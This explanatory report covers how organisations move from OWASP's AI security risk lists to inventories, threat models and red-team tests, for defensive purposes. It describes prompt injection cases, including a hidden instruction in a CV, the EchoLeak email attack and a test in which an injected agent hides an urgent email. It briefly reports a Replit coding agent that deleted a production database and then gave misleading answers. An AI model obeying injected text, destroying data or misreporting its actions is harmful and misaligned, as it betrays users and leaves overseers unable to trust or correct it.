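# Adopting AI security risk lists in organisations: from awareness to threat modelling and red-team testing

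## What an AI security risk list is and what an organisation does with it

An AI security risk list is a short published list of the most important ways AI systems fail or attackers abuse them. Its main purpose is to raise awareness. The best-known examples come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose volunteers publish free security guidance. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications (the LLM Top 10), whose current edition dates from August 2026, covers software that runs on large language models. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* compares it to the original OWASP Top 10, which covers web applications. A companion list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the Agentic Top 10), came out in December 2025 and covers agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions as well as produce text.

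OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new LLM Top 10 in its first 48 hours. Reading the list gives people a vocabulary and a rough sense of what goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether their own systems would withstand any of these risks. To find out, an organisation has to identify the AI systems it runs, decide which to examine most closely, work out how an attacker could get at each one, choose protective measures and check them, and then let someone try to break in.

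### How an application built on a language model works

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An application wraps the model in ordinary software that assembles its input. The organisation that runs the application, called the operator, supplies standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user adds a question or request. Many applications also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents from a store and add them to the input before the model answers.

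Retrieval systems usually select documents by their similarity to the user's query. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes the common setup, in which an embedding model E turns each stored document D and the query q into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The software compares E(q) with every E(D) by cosine similarity, a score between −1 and 1 for how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and passes the K highest-scoring documents to the language model. The score measures how similar the content is and takes no account of who wrote it, so the software ranks a page that an outsider has managed to get into the store in the same way as the company handbook.

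*RAISED* (2026) describes an agent as a model running in a loop. The agent receives a system prompt, a request and a list of tools. At each turn, the model either calls a tool, which changes something in its surroundings and returns a result, or writes a final answer. After a tool call, everything so far becomes the input for the next turn. For example, a hypothetical shop's customer-support agent reads email, searches internal documents and issues refunds. By the time it decides on a refund, its input contains the shop's rules, the customer's email, a few policy documents and an order record, one after another.

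All of this reaches the model as a single stream of tokens. Developers label the parts with role tags (such as system, user and tool) and train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives the usual order, in which system instructions take precedence over user instructions, and user instructions over any in third-party content. But models learn to follow this hierarchy through training, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

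Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, trace the problem to the first step of processing. The model converts tokens to vectors through one shared table, so the word "write" gets the same vector whether the shop's owner or a stranger typed it. They then ask how well any detector could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

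P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations) to 1 (the distributions do not overlap at all). At a TV of 0.98 the best conceivable detector still errs once in a hundred. Combining this with the fact that training covers only finitely many of the endless ways to encode the same content, they prove that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. For the deeper layers the overlap is an assumption, though a plausible one, and the theorem puts no figure on how often attacks succeed. It also does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead, which is a good reason to put the decision there.

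Evidence from inside working models is consistent with this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical web text wrapped in different role tags, so that it could learn only the effect of the tags. When they ran it on a conversation about gardening, style affected the scores more than the tags did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

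### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example. A recruiter uses a model to score how well each CV meets the job requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the employer's request and the candidate's instruction in the same stream of text and may act on either. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never interacts with the system directly.

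Older technologies had the same fault, and it was fixed. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how telephone switches once took commands over the same line as the voice, so callers could control them by whistling into the handset. A 1980s standard ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers stop it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from reading the form's contents as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token. His post treats the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider can persuade to misuse its privileges. On that view, the support agent's designer should plan for an attacker who can use the refund tool directly.

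Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email or document would not work either. *RAISED* points out that tool results may legitimately contain instructions, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, and an agent that ignores them all cannot finish its work.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including some against every model. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their defined goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they were trying to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks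 and do not estimate how often real attacks occur. Even the lowest rate, one success in 200 attempts, matters for a support inbox, because anyone can send email to it.

### The entries of the two lists

The 2026 LLM Top 10 distinguishes between a model as a component and a model as an actor. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the document, the LLM Top 10 covers models that work as one part of an application, while the Agentic Top 10 covers models that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and affect other systems. The CV scorer is a component because it outputs a number and a recruiter decides what to do with it. The support agent is an actor because it pays out money, but it needs both lists because it is also an ordinary application with a document store and a system prompt that could leak.

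| LLM Top 10 (2026) | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential or personal data gets out through an unauthorised channel |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | The system has more tools, permissions or autonomy than its work needs |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | A third-party model, dataset or add-on arrives flawed or altered |
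| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the training data or the model itself |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Uncapped use runs up costs, blocks the service or lets an attacker copy the model |
| LLM07 Misinformation | False but credible output misleads a person or triggers a wrong action |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Users see the system prompt, tool descriptions or internal policy text |
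| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Flaws in the retrieval store let attackers plant results or read others' data |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it |

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives this order, as do Invicti and Real Python. Some press reports give a different one. Cyber Security News, for example, put misinformation eighth, hidden context exposure ninth and unbounded consumption last. The numbers also change between editions. LLM03 meant supply chain in 2025 and now means excessive agency, so anyone who writes "LLM03" in a contract or a bug report should add the year.

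| Agentic Top 10 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text turns the agent towards someone else's objective |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights that its task should not carry |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or outside agent that it loads while running brings in malicious behaviour |
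| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or a document store steers later tasks |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged, altered or replayed messages from one another |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through a chain of linked agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent sounds convincing |
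| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives a real incident for most of these risks. The example for goal hijack is EchoLeak, in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out internal data without the victim clicking anything. The example for rogue agents is a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The two lists overlap, since goal hijack is largely prompt injection against a model that can act.

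### Other kinds of document

Security teams use these lists alongside similar-looking publications that serve other purposes. Prompt injection appears in all of them, so it is a useful example for comparing them. Readers use an awareness list such as the LLM Top 10 to learn what commonly goes wrong. It lists prompt injection first, with a description, some scenarios and general advice.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. In ATLAS, prompt injection has the identifier AML.T0051, which *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a personal reference site, lists beside the 2025 edition's LLM01 and ASI01. Analysts can use such identifiers to describe an incident or plan an attack exercise in terms that other teams will recognise.

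A control catalogue lists technical or organisational measures, called controls, that prevent, limit or detect threats. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of its AI Exchange, pairs prompt injection and other attacks through a system's inputs with controls against them. An assessor uses a verification standard to check that a control is in place and works. OWASP's Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS) lists testable security requirements at three levels.

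An appendix to the 2026 LLM Top 10 maps its ten entries to nine outside frameworks, including ATLAS and a control catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance. The mapping saves a good deal of searching, but it only shows where two documents cover the same subject. A team that has ticked off a mapped entry has found the relevant guidance but still has to apply it.

### Why an entry is neither a threat nor a test

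"Prompt injection" names a class of attack, while a threat to a specific system includes an attacker, a way in, an effect, and any defences in place. For the support agent, one threat is that a stranger emails the support address and gets a refund on someone else's order because the refund tool never checks who owns the order. Another is that the stranger gets the agent to quote an internal document in its reply. Both fall under LLM01, but they need different controls, because checking ownership in the refund tool stops only the first.

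Some entries will not apply to a given system. OWASP's AI Exchange has told readers to rule threats in or out by the system's features. For example, a team whose training data is not sensitive can drop the threats to that data's confidentiality. Sotiropoulos (2026) uses slides in *Agentic Security* to pick out the entries to focus on for each type of agent. For a ready-made assistant in office software, the slides list ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09. For a single agent built in-house, they list seven entries, leaving out insecure communication between agents because there is no second agent. These are suggestions about emphasis, and a team still has to look at its own design.

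An entry on a risk list also cannot be run as a test, because a test needs a starting situation, a place where the attacker can put text, and a result that counts as success. In one competition scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls part of a marketing message. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a notice about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked the tool calls for the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the final reply concealed it. The term "prompt injection" specifies none of these details, so a supplier who claims to have "tested against the OWASP Top 10" has not yet described the test.

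### The stages from list to test

OWASP (2025) calls the Agentic Top 10 a "starting point". The table shows what comes next. The job titles are typical, and one person in a small firm may hold several.

| Stage | Input | Work | Output | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Risk lists; purchasing and software records | Find the AI systems in use, name their owners, train staff | Inventory of systems with owners | Head of security |
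| Sorting by risk | The inventory | Judge what each system can reach and what harm could follow | A level of scrutiny for each system | Risk manager |
| Threat modelling | One system's design; lists and technique catalogues as prompts | Work out who could attack it, how, and with what effect | Threat model, a written account of those attacks and what stands in their way | Lead developer, with a security engineer |
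| Control requirements and verification | Threat model; control catalogue; verification standard | Choose controls, state each as a checkable requirement, gather evidence | Record of which controls work, fail or are missing | Development lead, with an independent assessor |
| Red-team testing | Threat model; working system; agreed rules | Authorised testers attack the system as an adversary would; developers fix and testers retest | Findings, attack success rates and residual risk, the risk that remains | Red-team lead; the system's owner accepts the residual risk |

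OWASP's AI Exchange follows much the same steps under the headings of ordinary risk management. The organisation identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and impact, treats them, and arranges who is responsible. In practice, later steps also lead to changes in earlier ones. If a red team finds an attack that nobody had thought of, the organisation adds it to the threat model and probably changes the control requirements too.

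The last column is the easiest to leave blank, because so many parts of an AI system come from other organisations. The AI Exchange's default is that the organisation that builds and deploys the system is responsible for a threat. The shop connected the refund tool, so responsibility falls to the shop by default, even if it bought its language model from one company and its email software from another.

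## How the lists are compiled and what a rank means

Whether a security team should start at LLM01 and work down depends on how OWASP ranked the entries. Earlier editions of the LLM Top 10 relied on a vote among practitioners. The 2026 edition combines such a vote with a record of real incidents.

### Turning votes and incidents into an order

ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes the method with comments from Steve Wilson, the project's founder. The project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to group the records. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were left out. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the ranking. The risks were still theoretical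 when the first list came out.

The vote by hundreds of practitioners counts for three quarters of the result, and the incident data counts for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and a single noisy year of data could otherwise overturn it. They say a quarter is enough to shift an entry "by a tier" where opinion and evidence differ widely.

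Weights alone do not settle an order. Votes and incident counts come in different units, so someone has to put them on a common scale first, and the accounts by ReversingLabs and Invicti do not give one. A simple version would score each entry from 0 to 100 on both measures and compute

S = 0.75V + 0.25I

where V is the vote score and I the incident score. The table applies this formula to five invented entries with invented scores.

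| Invented entry | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score | Place by vote | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 75.0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 66 | 40 | 59.5 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 62 | 30 | 54.0 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 54 | 90 | 63.0 | 5 | 3 |

Entry E moves from fifth to third, while entry A finishes first despite ranking last on incidents. With these weights, an entry passes one that ranked above it in the vote only if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in votes. E trails C by 12 points in the vote but leads it by 50 in incidents, so it moves ahead of C. It trails B by 26 points in the vote and leads it by only 30 in incidents, so it stays behind B.

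The ranking also depends on the scale. Suppose the scorer ignores the margins and awards five points for first place on each measure, four for second and so on. A and B then tie for first with 4 points each, C has 3, and D and E tie for fourth with 2. E has gained almost nothing, although the votes and incidents are the same.

The real list suggests that OWASP probably used a scale that counts the size of the voters' preference for prompt injection, as it does for entry A, and not only its place in the vote. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have fallen outside the top ten on incidents alone, so its average place could be no better than 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. According to Invicti, the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If it stood second on both, its average place would be 2, and ranking by average place would have put it first overall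 instead of second, where it finished.

### Where practitioners and the record disagree

Misinformation has the widest gap on the list between votes and recorded incidents. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh. The proposed explanation is that people still picture a chatbot giving a wrong answer to someone who can ignore it, while in newer systems the answer goes straight into another program. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist, which an engineer may spend three hours looking for. Similarly, the shop's support agent could get the returns policy wrong and refund a purchase that no longer qualifies.

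Neither example involves an attacker, which may be why voters ranked the entry so low. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's commentary, suggests that practitioners' instincts come from risks with an attacker behind them, such as injection, leaks and poisoning. It also says the incident record shows that failures without an attacker are the most expensive. But a count of incidents does not measure cost, because a fabricated bug report and a stolen customer database each add one to the total.

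Prompt injection has the opposite pattern, with first place in the vote but few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". As quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it argues that security teams work so hard to stop injection that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which makes the danger look smaller than it is.

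### Testing the defense effect

The idea is plausible and familiar from other fields. A town with good flood barriers, for example, records few floods. But on this reasoning either count would support first place, a low one as a sign of successful defence and a high one as a sign of danger. Other evidence is needed to show that defence explains a low count, because several other causes would produce the same number.

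| Possible cause of the low count | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Logs of attempted and blocked attacks; success rates in well-defended and poorly defended organisations |
| Few attackers try | The same logs, which would show few attempts even where defences are weak |
| Victims do not report successful attacks | Confidential surveys or insurance claims, compared with the public record |
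| Classifiers file the incidents under another entry | A sample that people relabel, recording the way in and the harm separately |
| The databases mostly collect flaws in software products | Separate counts for the vulnerability databases and the AI-harm database |

Reporting bias could easily affect incidents involving the support agent. For example, a stranger might email the agent and obtain a refund on someone else's order. The shop would notice at the end of the month, reverse the payment and tighten the refund tool. It would have little reason to tell anyone outside, and might never learn that the email contained instructions aimed at the model. Misinformation can be more visible, since people can complain about a false public statement and journalists can quote it.

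Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose confidential interviews uncover 50 successful prompt injections and 50 harmful cases of misinformation, and the public databases contain 2 of the injections (4%) and 20 of the misinformation cases (40%). If the databases hold 100 injections and 400 misinformation cases in total, the true numbers would be about 2,500 and 1,000, so injections would be more common than misinformation, the reverse of the order in the databases. This assumes that the interviews cover a fair sample of organisations.

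The sources also favour flaws in widely used products. A vulnerability database typically describes a flaw in a named product, such as Copilot, which its maker can fix in a later version. The shop assembled its agent itself and nobody else runs it, so the missing ownership check would probably never receive a database entry, however much it cost the shop in refunds.

Incidents are hard to classify because one incident can involve several entries. EchoLeak, the email attack that could draw internal data out of Copilot, fits under prompt injection if incidents are sorted by how the attack gets in, but under sensitive information disclosure if they are sorted by harm. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language guide to the OWASP document, describes a diagram in the document that puts the ways in on an outer ring, weaknesses that make an attack worse on a middle ring,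 and the final impacts at the centre. The middle ring contains excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling, which OWASP draws with dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. A classifier that assigns each record to a single entry leaves out these connections between entries.

There are also enough unsorted records that they could affect the ranking. If all 1,075 were prompt injections, that entry would make up at least 14% of the full collection. At most seven categories can each hold a share that large, so prompt injection would rank in the top seven. This is an extreme hypothetical, but records too vague to sort may well include many in which a model simply "did something odd".

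The limited evidence on the defences themselves is mixed. Most attempts failed in the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran, which fits the idea that models now resist most attacks, though no model withstood them all. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti accepts that defences can lower the count, but describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended. A low count for those attacks is therefore more likely to reflect few attempts or few reports.

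The defense effect is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but the incident counts cannot confirm it. If it is right, the low count results from other people's precautions, so it gives no reassurance to an organisation that has built no defences.

### What moved between editions

Respan, a company that sells AI testing tools, traces each entry back to the first list. The table uses its mapping to show every entry's rank in each edition, with older names in brackets.

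| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 (Model Denial of Service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (Overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | none | 7 (System Prompt Leakage) | 8 |
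| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | none | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Six of the ten entries kept the same relative order from 2025 to 2026, although some of their ranks changed. The four that moved relative to them were excessive agency, unbounded consumption, misinformation and improper output handling. Supply chain and poisoning each dropped one place only because excessive agency moved above them.

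Excessive agency rose because practitioners' views and reported incidents both supported a higher rank. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that agents with memory, tools and permissions had become the norm by 2026. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, notes that little was added to the entry's text and concludes that a risk people had already foreseen was now occurring in practice. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize disputes the new position, arguing that a system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it may leave an organisation less secure. His argument is more about the remedy than about how often the problem occurs, and an agent can have wide freedom to propose repairs without having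 the power to issue refunds.

Unbounded consumption gained four places and excessive agency three, although Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list. OWASP rewrote the unbounded consumption entry around costs that an attacker can impose cheaply. A single request may set off a long stretch of reasoning, several tool calls and repeated retries, all of which the operator pays for. According to Mend.io, the entry rose because of the vote, while misinformation rose because of the incidents. Their ranks, sixth and seventh, do not show this difference.

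Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to last, even though its scope grew. It now also covers terminals that execute control codes hidden in a model's output, and programs that automatically load links from that output, which can send data to an attacker. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the fall was "a relative move on a crowded list" and did not mean output handling had become safe. His explanation is hard to check without the underlying scores.

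OWASP renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and moved it from seventh to eighth. The old name referred only to the operator's standing instructions. The new entry also covers tool descriptions, internal policy text that the system retrieves, and anything else the user is not supposed to see. OWASP advises designers to assume that outsiders will discover all of it. For the shop, that means keeping passwords out of the prompt and never relying on a secret refund threshold as the only check on a payment.

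Such changes of scope also affect the ranking. Respan reports that OWASP widened existing entries because thin new categories would have fragmented the list. For example, OWASP put attacks hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants under improper output handling. This keeps the list readable, but a wider category collects more incidents. If OWASP had listed image-based injection separately, that entry and the remaining prompt injection entry would each have had a lower count than the combined one.

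A risk's rank can therefore change between 2025 and 2026 because of new opinions, new definitions or the new method. To separate these causes, a reader would need to compare the 2026 vote alone with the 2025 vote. The method seems to account for most of the change in misinformation's rank, since voters still placed it near the bottom.

Organisations also need to know which edition they are reading. OWASP (2026) dates the new edition 3 August, but on 12 August Eric found that the project's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and stated that no newer version existed.

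### How OWASP compiled the Agentic Top 10

OWASP (2025) describes a different process for the Agentic Top 10, which took more than a year of research and review and drew on input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. A review board then evaluated the list. Its members included representatives of the US standards agency NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

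OWASP's announcement mentions no vote and no weighting of incidents. The project drew on real attacks, as the examples collected by Sotiropoulos and colleagues show, but examples establish only that something can happen, not that goal hijack (ASI01) is more common or more harmful than rogue agents (ASI10). The ASI numbers are therefore best used as labels. There is also no basis for treating third place on one of the two lists as equivalent to third place on the other.

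Both lists draw on people with products to sell. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is…*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the 2026 LLM Top 10, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity supports the project and sells agent security, said in OWASP's announcement that excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". That may be good advice, and people who defend systems professionally have knowledge that isn't in a database. A broad panel makes it harder for one company to push its own speciality up the list, but it helps less when the whole industry shares an enthusiasm.

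### What a rank can tell one organisation

A high rank in the LLM Top 10 means that many practitioners worry about a risk and, to a smaller extent, that it appears in public records. That is a good reason to ask whether the risk applies to one's own systems, but the rank does not estimate how likely it is in any of them. Estimating likelihood requires both a count of incidents and the number of systems in which they could have occurred. The web application Top 10 is better suited to estimating likelihood because it draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications. The LLM list has 6,639 sorted incidents but no matching count of the systems that ran without one.

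A rank also doesn't show how far apart two entries are. In the invented example, the first and second entries differ by 2.5 points and the second and third by 12, but a numbered list shows both gaps as one step.

Many organisations keep a risk register, a table that lists the likelihood, possible damage, person responsible and planned response for each of their risks. Sorting the register by OWASP rank replaces the organisation's knowledge of its own risks with an average across other organisations. The shop's register might contain a fraudulent refund and a leaked internal document, both of which fall under LLM01. Sorting by rank would give them the same priority, even if refunds can reach thousands of pounds a day and the documents contain little beyond delivery times. Excessive agency ranks third, but it is almost irrelevant to a tool that only drafts marketing copy for an editor and cannot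 take actions itself.

Eric reads OWASP's ring diagram in much the same way. Attacks run from the outer ring inwards, while defenders start at the centre by asking which impact would be worst for their system, then work outwards. For the shop, that is probably money paid to the wrong person. For a clinic that uses a model to summarise patients' notes, it might be disclosure of the notes or a false summary that a doctor believes. The two organisations could therefore sensibly start with different entries on the same list.

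A new edition gives an organisation a reason to reopen its risk register and look for gaps. Changes in what an entry covers are more useful for this than changes in its rank. If the shop's staff read the agent's replies on a screen that automatically loads images from links, customer data could leak in a way that the 2026 entry on improper output handling describes. The shop should look into this, even though the entry now ranks last.

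## Awareness: finding the systems, naming owners and training staff

An organisation can only apply a risk list to the AI systems it knows it has. The awareness stage must therefore produce an inventory of those systems, a named owner for each, a vocabulary shared by all departments, and a first entry in the risk register for any system that could do harm. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* also advises organisations to start by identifying every AI system in operation and assigning clear ownership of its risk.

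### Finding the systems

Approved AI projects are easy to find because someone had to request funding for them. Shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge or approval, is harder to find. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists typical uses such as drafting documents, reviewing code and writing to customers, and reports that unapproved tools often stay in use for long periods.

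*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares what the main technical sources of evidence can show. The table adds purchasing records and staff surveys.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing and expense records | Paid subscriptions and model bills | Free tools, and AI features that a supplier adds later |
| Network logs | Connections to known AI services | Which program made the connection, models that run on the laptop itself, and often laptops away from the office |
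| Software inventory | Installed products | Home-made scripts, and whether anyone uses the product |
| Data-loss alerts | Sensitive data on its way to an AI service | Tools that handle no flagged data |
| Scans of staff computers | Programs, settings and connections on each machine | Agents that run in the cloud or inside a virtual machine |
| Staff survey | What people use AI for, including home-made tools | Whatever people prefer not to admit |

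A scan of staff laptops would miss the shop's support agent because it runs on a server, but the agent would appear on the monthly bill for the model. A script that a warehouse manager wrote to sort delivery complaints might appear only in the survey.

Home-made agents leave fewer traces than commercial ones. On one Windows computer, Canale and Soulis found evidence of the commercial coding agent Claude Code in all six places they looked, including its installation records, settings and history. A short Python script that did similar things left only a connection to a model provider and a command shell that it had started. Those two traces aren't enough to identify an agent, because an ordinary installer also connects to a remote server and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested this with "behavioural twins", which run the same program as an agent but connect it to a non-AI service. Two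 rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin as an agent. Their own detector, which also checks whether the remote server belongs to a known AI service, flagged no twins and found each of 12 test agents in most runs. However, a single scan caught an intermittently active agent only about a third of the time. The results show where each method fails, but they come from one machine and don't predict how much a company-wide scan would find.

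The detector shows users a notice about the company's policy, which they must acknowledge, but it doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking without visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to see. They also cite a 2025 global study in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI, so the same concern applies to surveys. An anonymous survey that asks which tasks people use AI for, and promises no penalties, will probably get more honest answers than a demand to declare unauthorised software. It can at least show which departments to visit first.

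An organisation can use two independent sources to estimate how many AI systems it has missed. Suppose purchasing records list 20 systems and a survey lists 15, with 10 appearing in both. The survey found half of the systems in the purchasing records. If it also found half of all systems, the total is about 30. Together, the two sources list 25, so about five are missing. This estimate is likely to be too low, because well-known tools tend to appear in both sources and small scripts in neither.

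The search also needs repeating, since agents can create further tools. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved tools, X, from one month to the next as

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

where δ is the share of tools that the organisation retires or staff abandon each month, φ the share that are themselves agents, σ the number of new tools each of those creates, A the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ the number of tools each of these employees creates. If σφ is larger than δ, the number grows exponentially. In their illustrative figures σφ is 0.10, so retiring 5% of tools a month is too little. Retiring 15% stops the growth, but only at ten unapproved tools per employee. Nobody has measured σ, so the model can't predict what will happen in a real company. It does show why a one-off inventory may go out of date quickly, and the organisation can't deliberately retire a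 tool that it hasn't found.

### What to record and who owns it

NIST's preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, published in December 2025, urges organisations to list their models, agents, access keys, datasets and permissions, and to map how data flows between them, according to a summary in National Law Review. This is a good basis, but a security record also has to state whose text can reach the model. Ordinary software inventories have no need for this field, but it is the most useful one for dealing with prompt injection.

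A completed record for the support agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers customers' email and issues refunds |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Builder | The shop's development team |
| Model | A commercial model on the supplier's servers; the record gives the exact version |
| Data it reaches | Support inbox, internal documents, all order records |
| Tools | Read and send email, search documents, look up orders, issue refunds |
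| Permissions | One account that can refund any order |
| Human approval | None before a refund |
| Who can put text in front of the model | Anyone who emails the support address; staff who edit the documents; developers who write the system prompt |
| Where its output goes | Customers, the payment system, and a staff screen that loads images automatically |
| Last review of permissions | At launch, nine months ago |
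| Open question | Does the refund tool check that the sender owns the order? |

The review date matters because permissions that were reasonable at launch can become dangerous later. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in four other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions the organisation checked only at launch. Other agents gradually came to trust its output. An attacker who took over a minor tool connected to it could then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs looked legitimate because a trusted agent had carried out each action.

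NIST's draft calls for a human to take responsibility for an AI system's actions, and for staff to have enough authority and budget to manage their systems. Naming an owner is of little use without that authority. The head of customer service is a sensible owner for the support agent if they can switch it off during a busy week and get developers' time to change it. A junior developer who knows how the agent works but can't make those decisions would be a poor choice.

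The owner can now write the first entry in the risk register: a stranger emails the agent and obtains a refund on someone else's order. The shop labels it LLM01:2026 and LLM03:2026 and enters a possible loss of thousands of pounds a day. It leaves the likelihood blank until someone has studied the design, rather than guessing it from those two entries' ranks on the list.

### What each role needs from a list

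OWASP names developers, architects, security teams and chief information security officers as the readers of the 2026 LLM Top 10. It doesn't mention buyers and other executives, who often decide which agents the organisation adopts and how much freedom each one gets. They need to be able to ask a useful question about the few entries that affect their decisions, but they don't need to learn all ten.

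Excessive agency is a good entry to practise on. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives its typical causes as too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, regardless of why the model malfunctioned. The support agent may have all three. For example, its email tool might be able to delete messages as well as read and send them, its account might be able to refund any order, and it might make payments without anyone's approval.

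| Role | What to take from the list | Question about excessive agency |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Attack scenarios and remedies for the features they are building | Which tools and permissions could we remove without stopping the agent from doing its job? |
| Security staff | Every entry, with its number and edition | If a stranger controlled the model's output for an hour, what could it do, and would we notice? |
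| Buyers | The entries that depend on a supplier | What can this product do without asking us, and which of those abilities can we switch off? |
| Executives | A few examples of harm and the owners' names | Which of our systems can spend money or change records without a person's approval, and who answers for each? |

Each question needs an answer about a particular system. For example, a developer at the shop could reply that the agent only needs to refund the sender's own orders, which leads directly to a change in the refund tool. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* similarly recommends that phone apps give the model few tools, keep each one narrow, and require human approval for high-impact operations.

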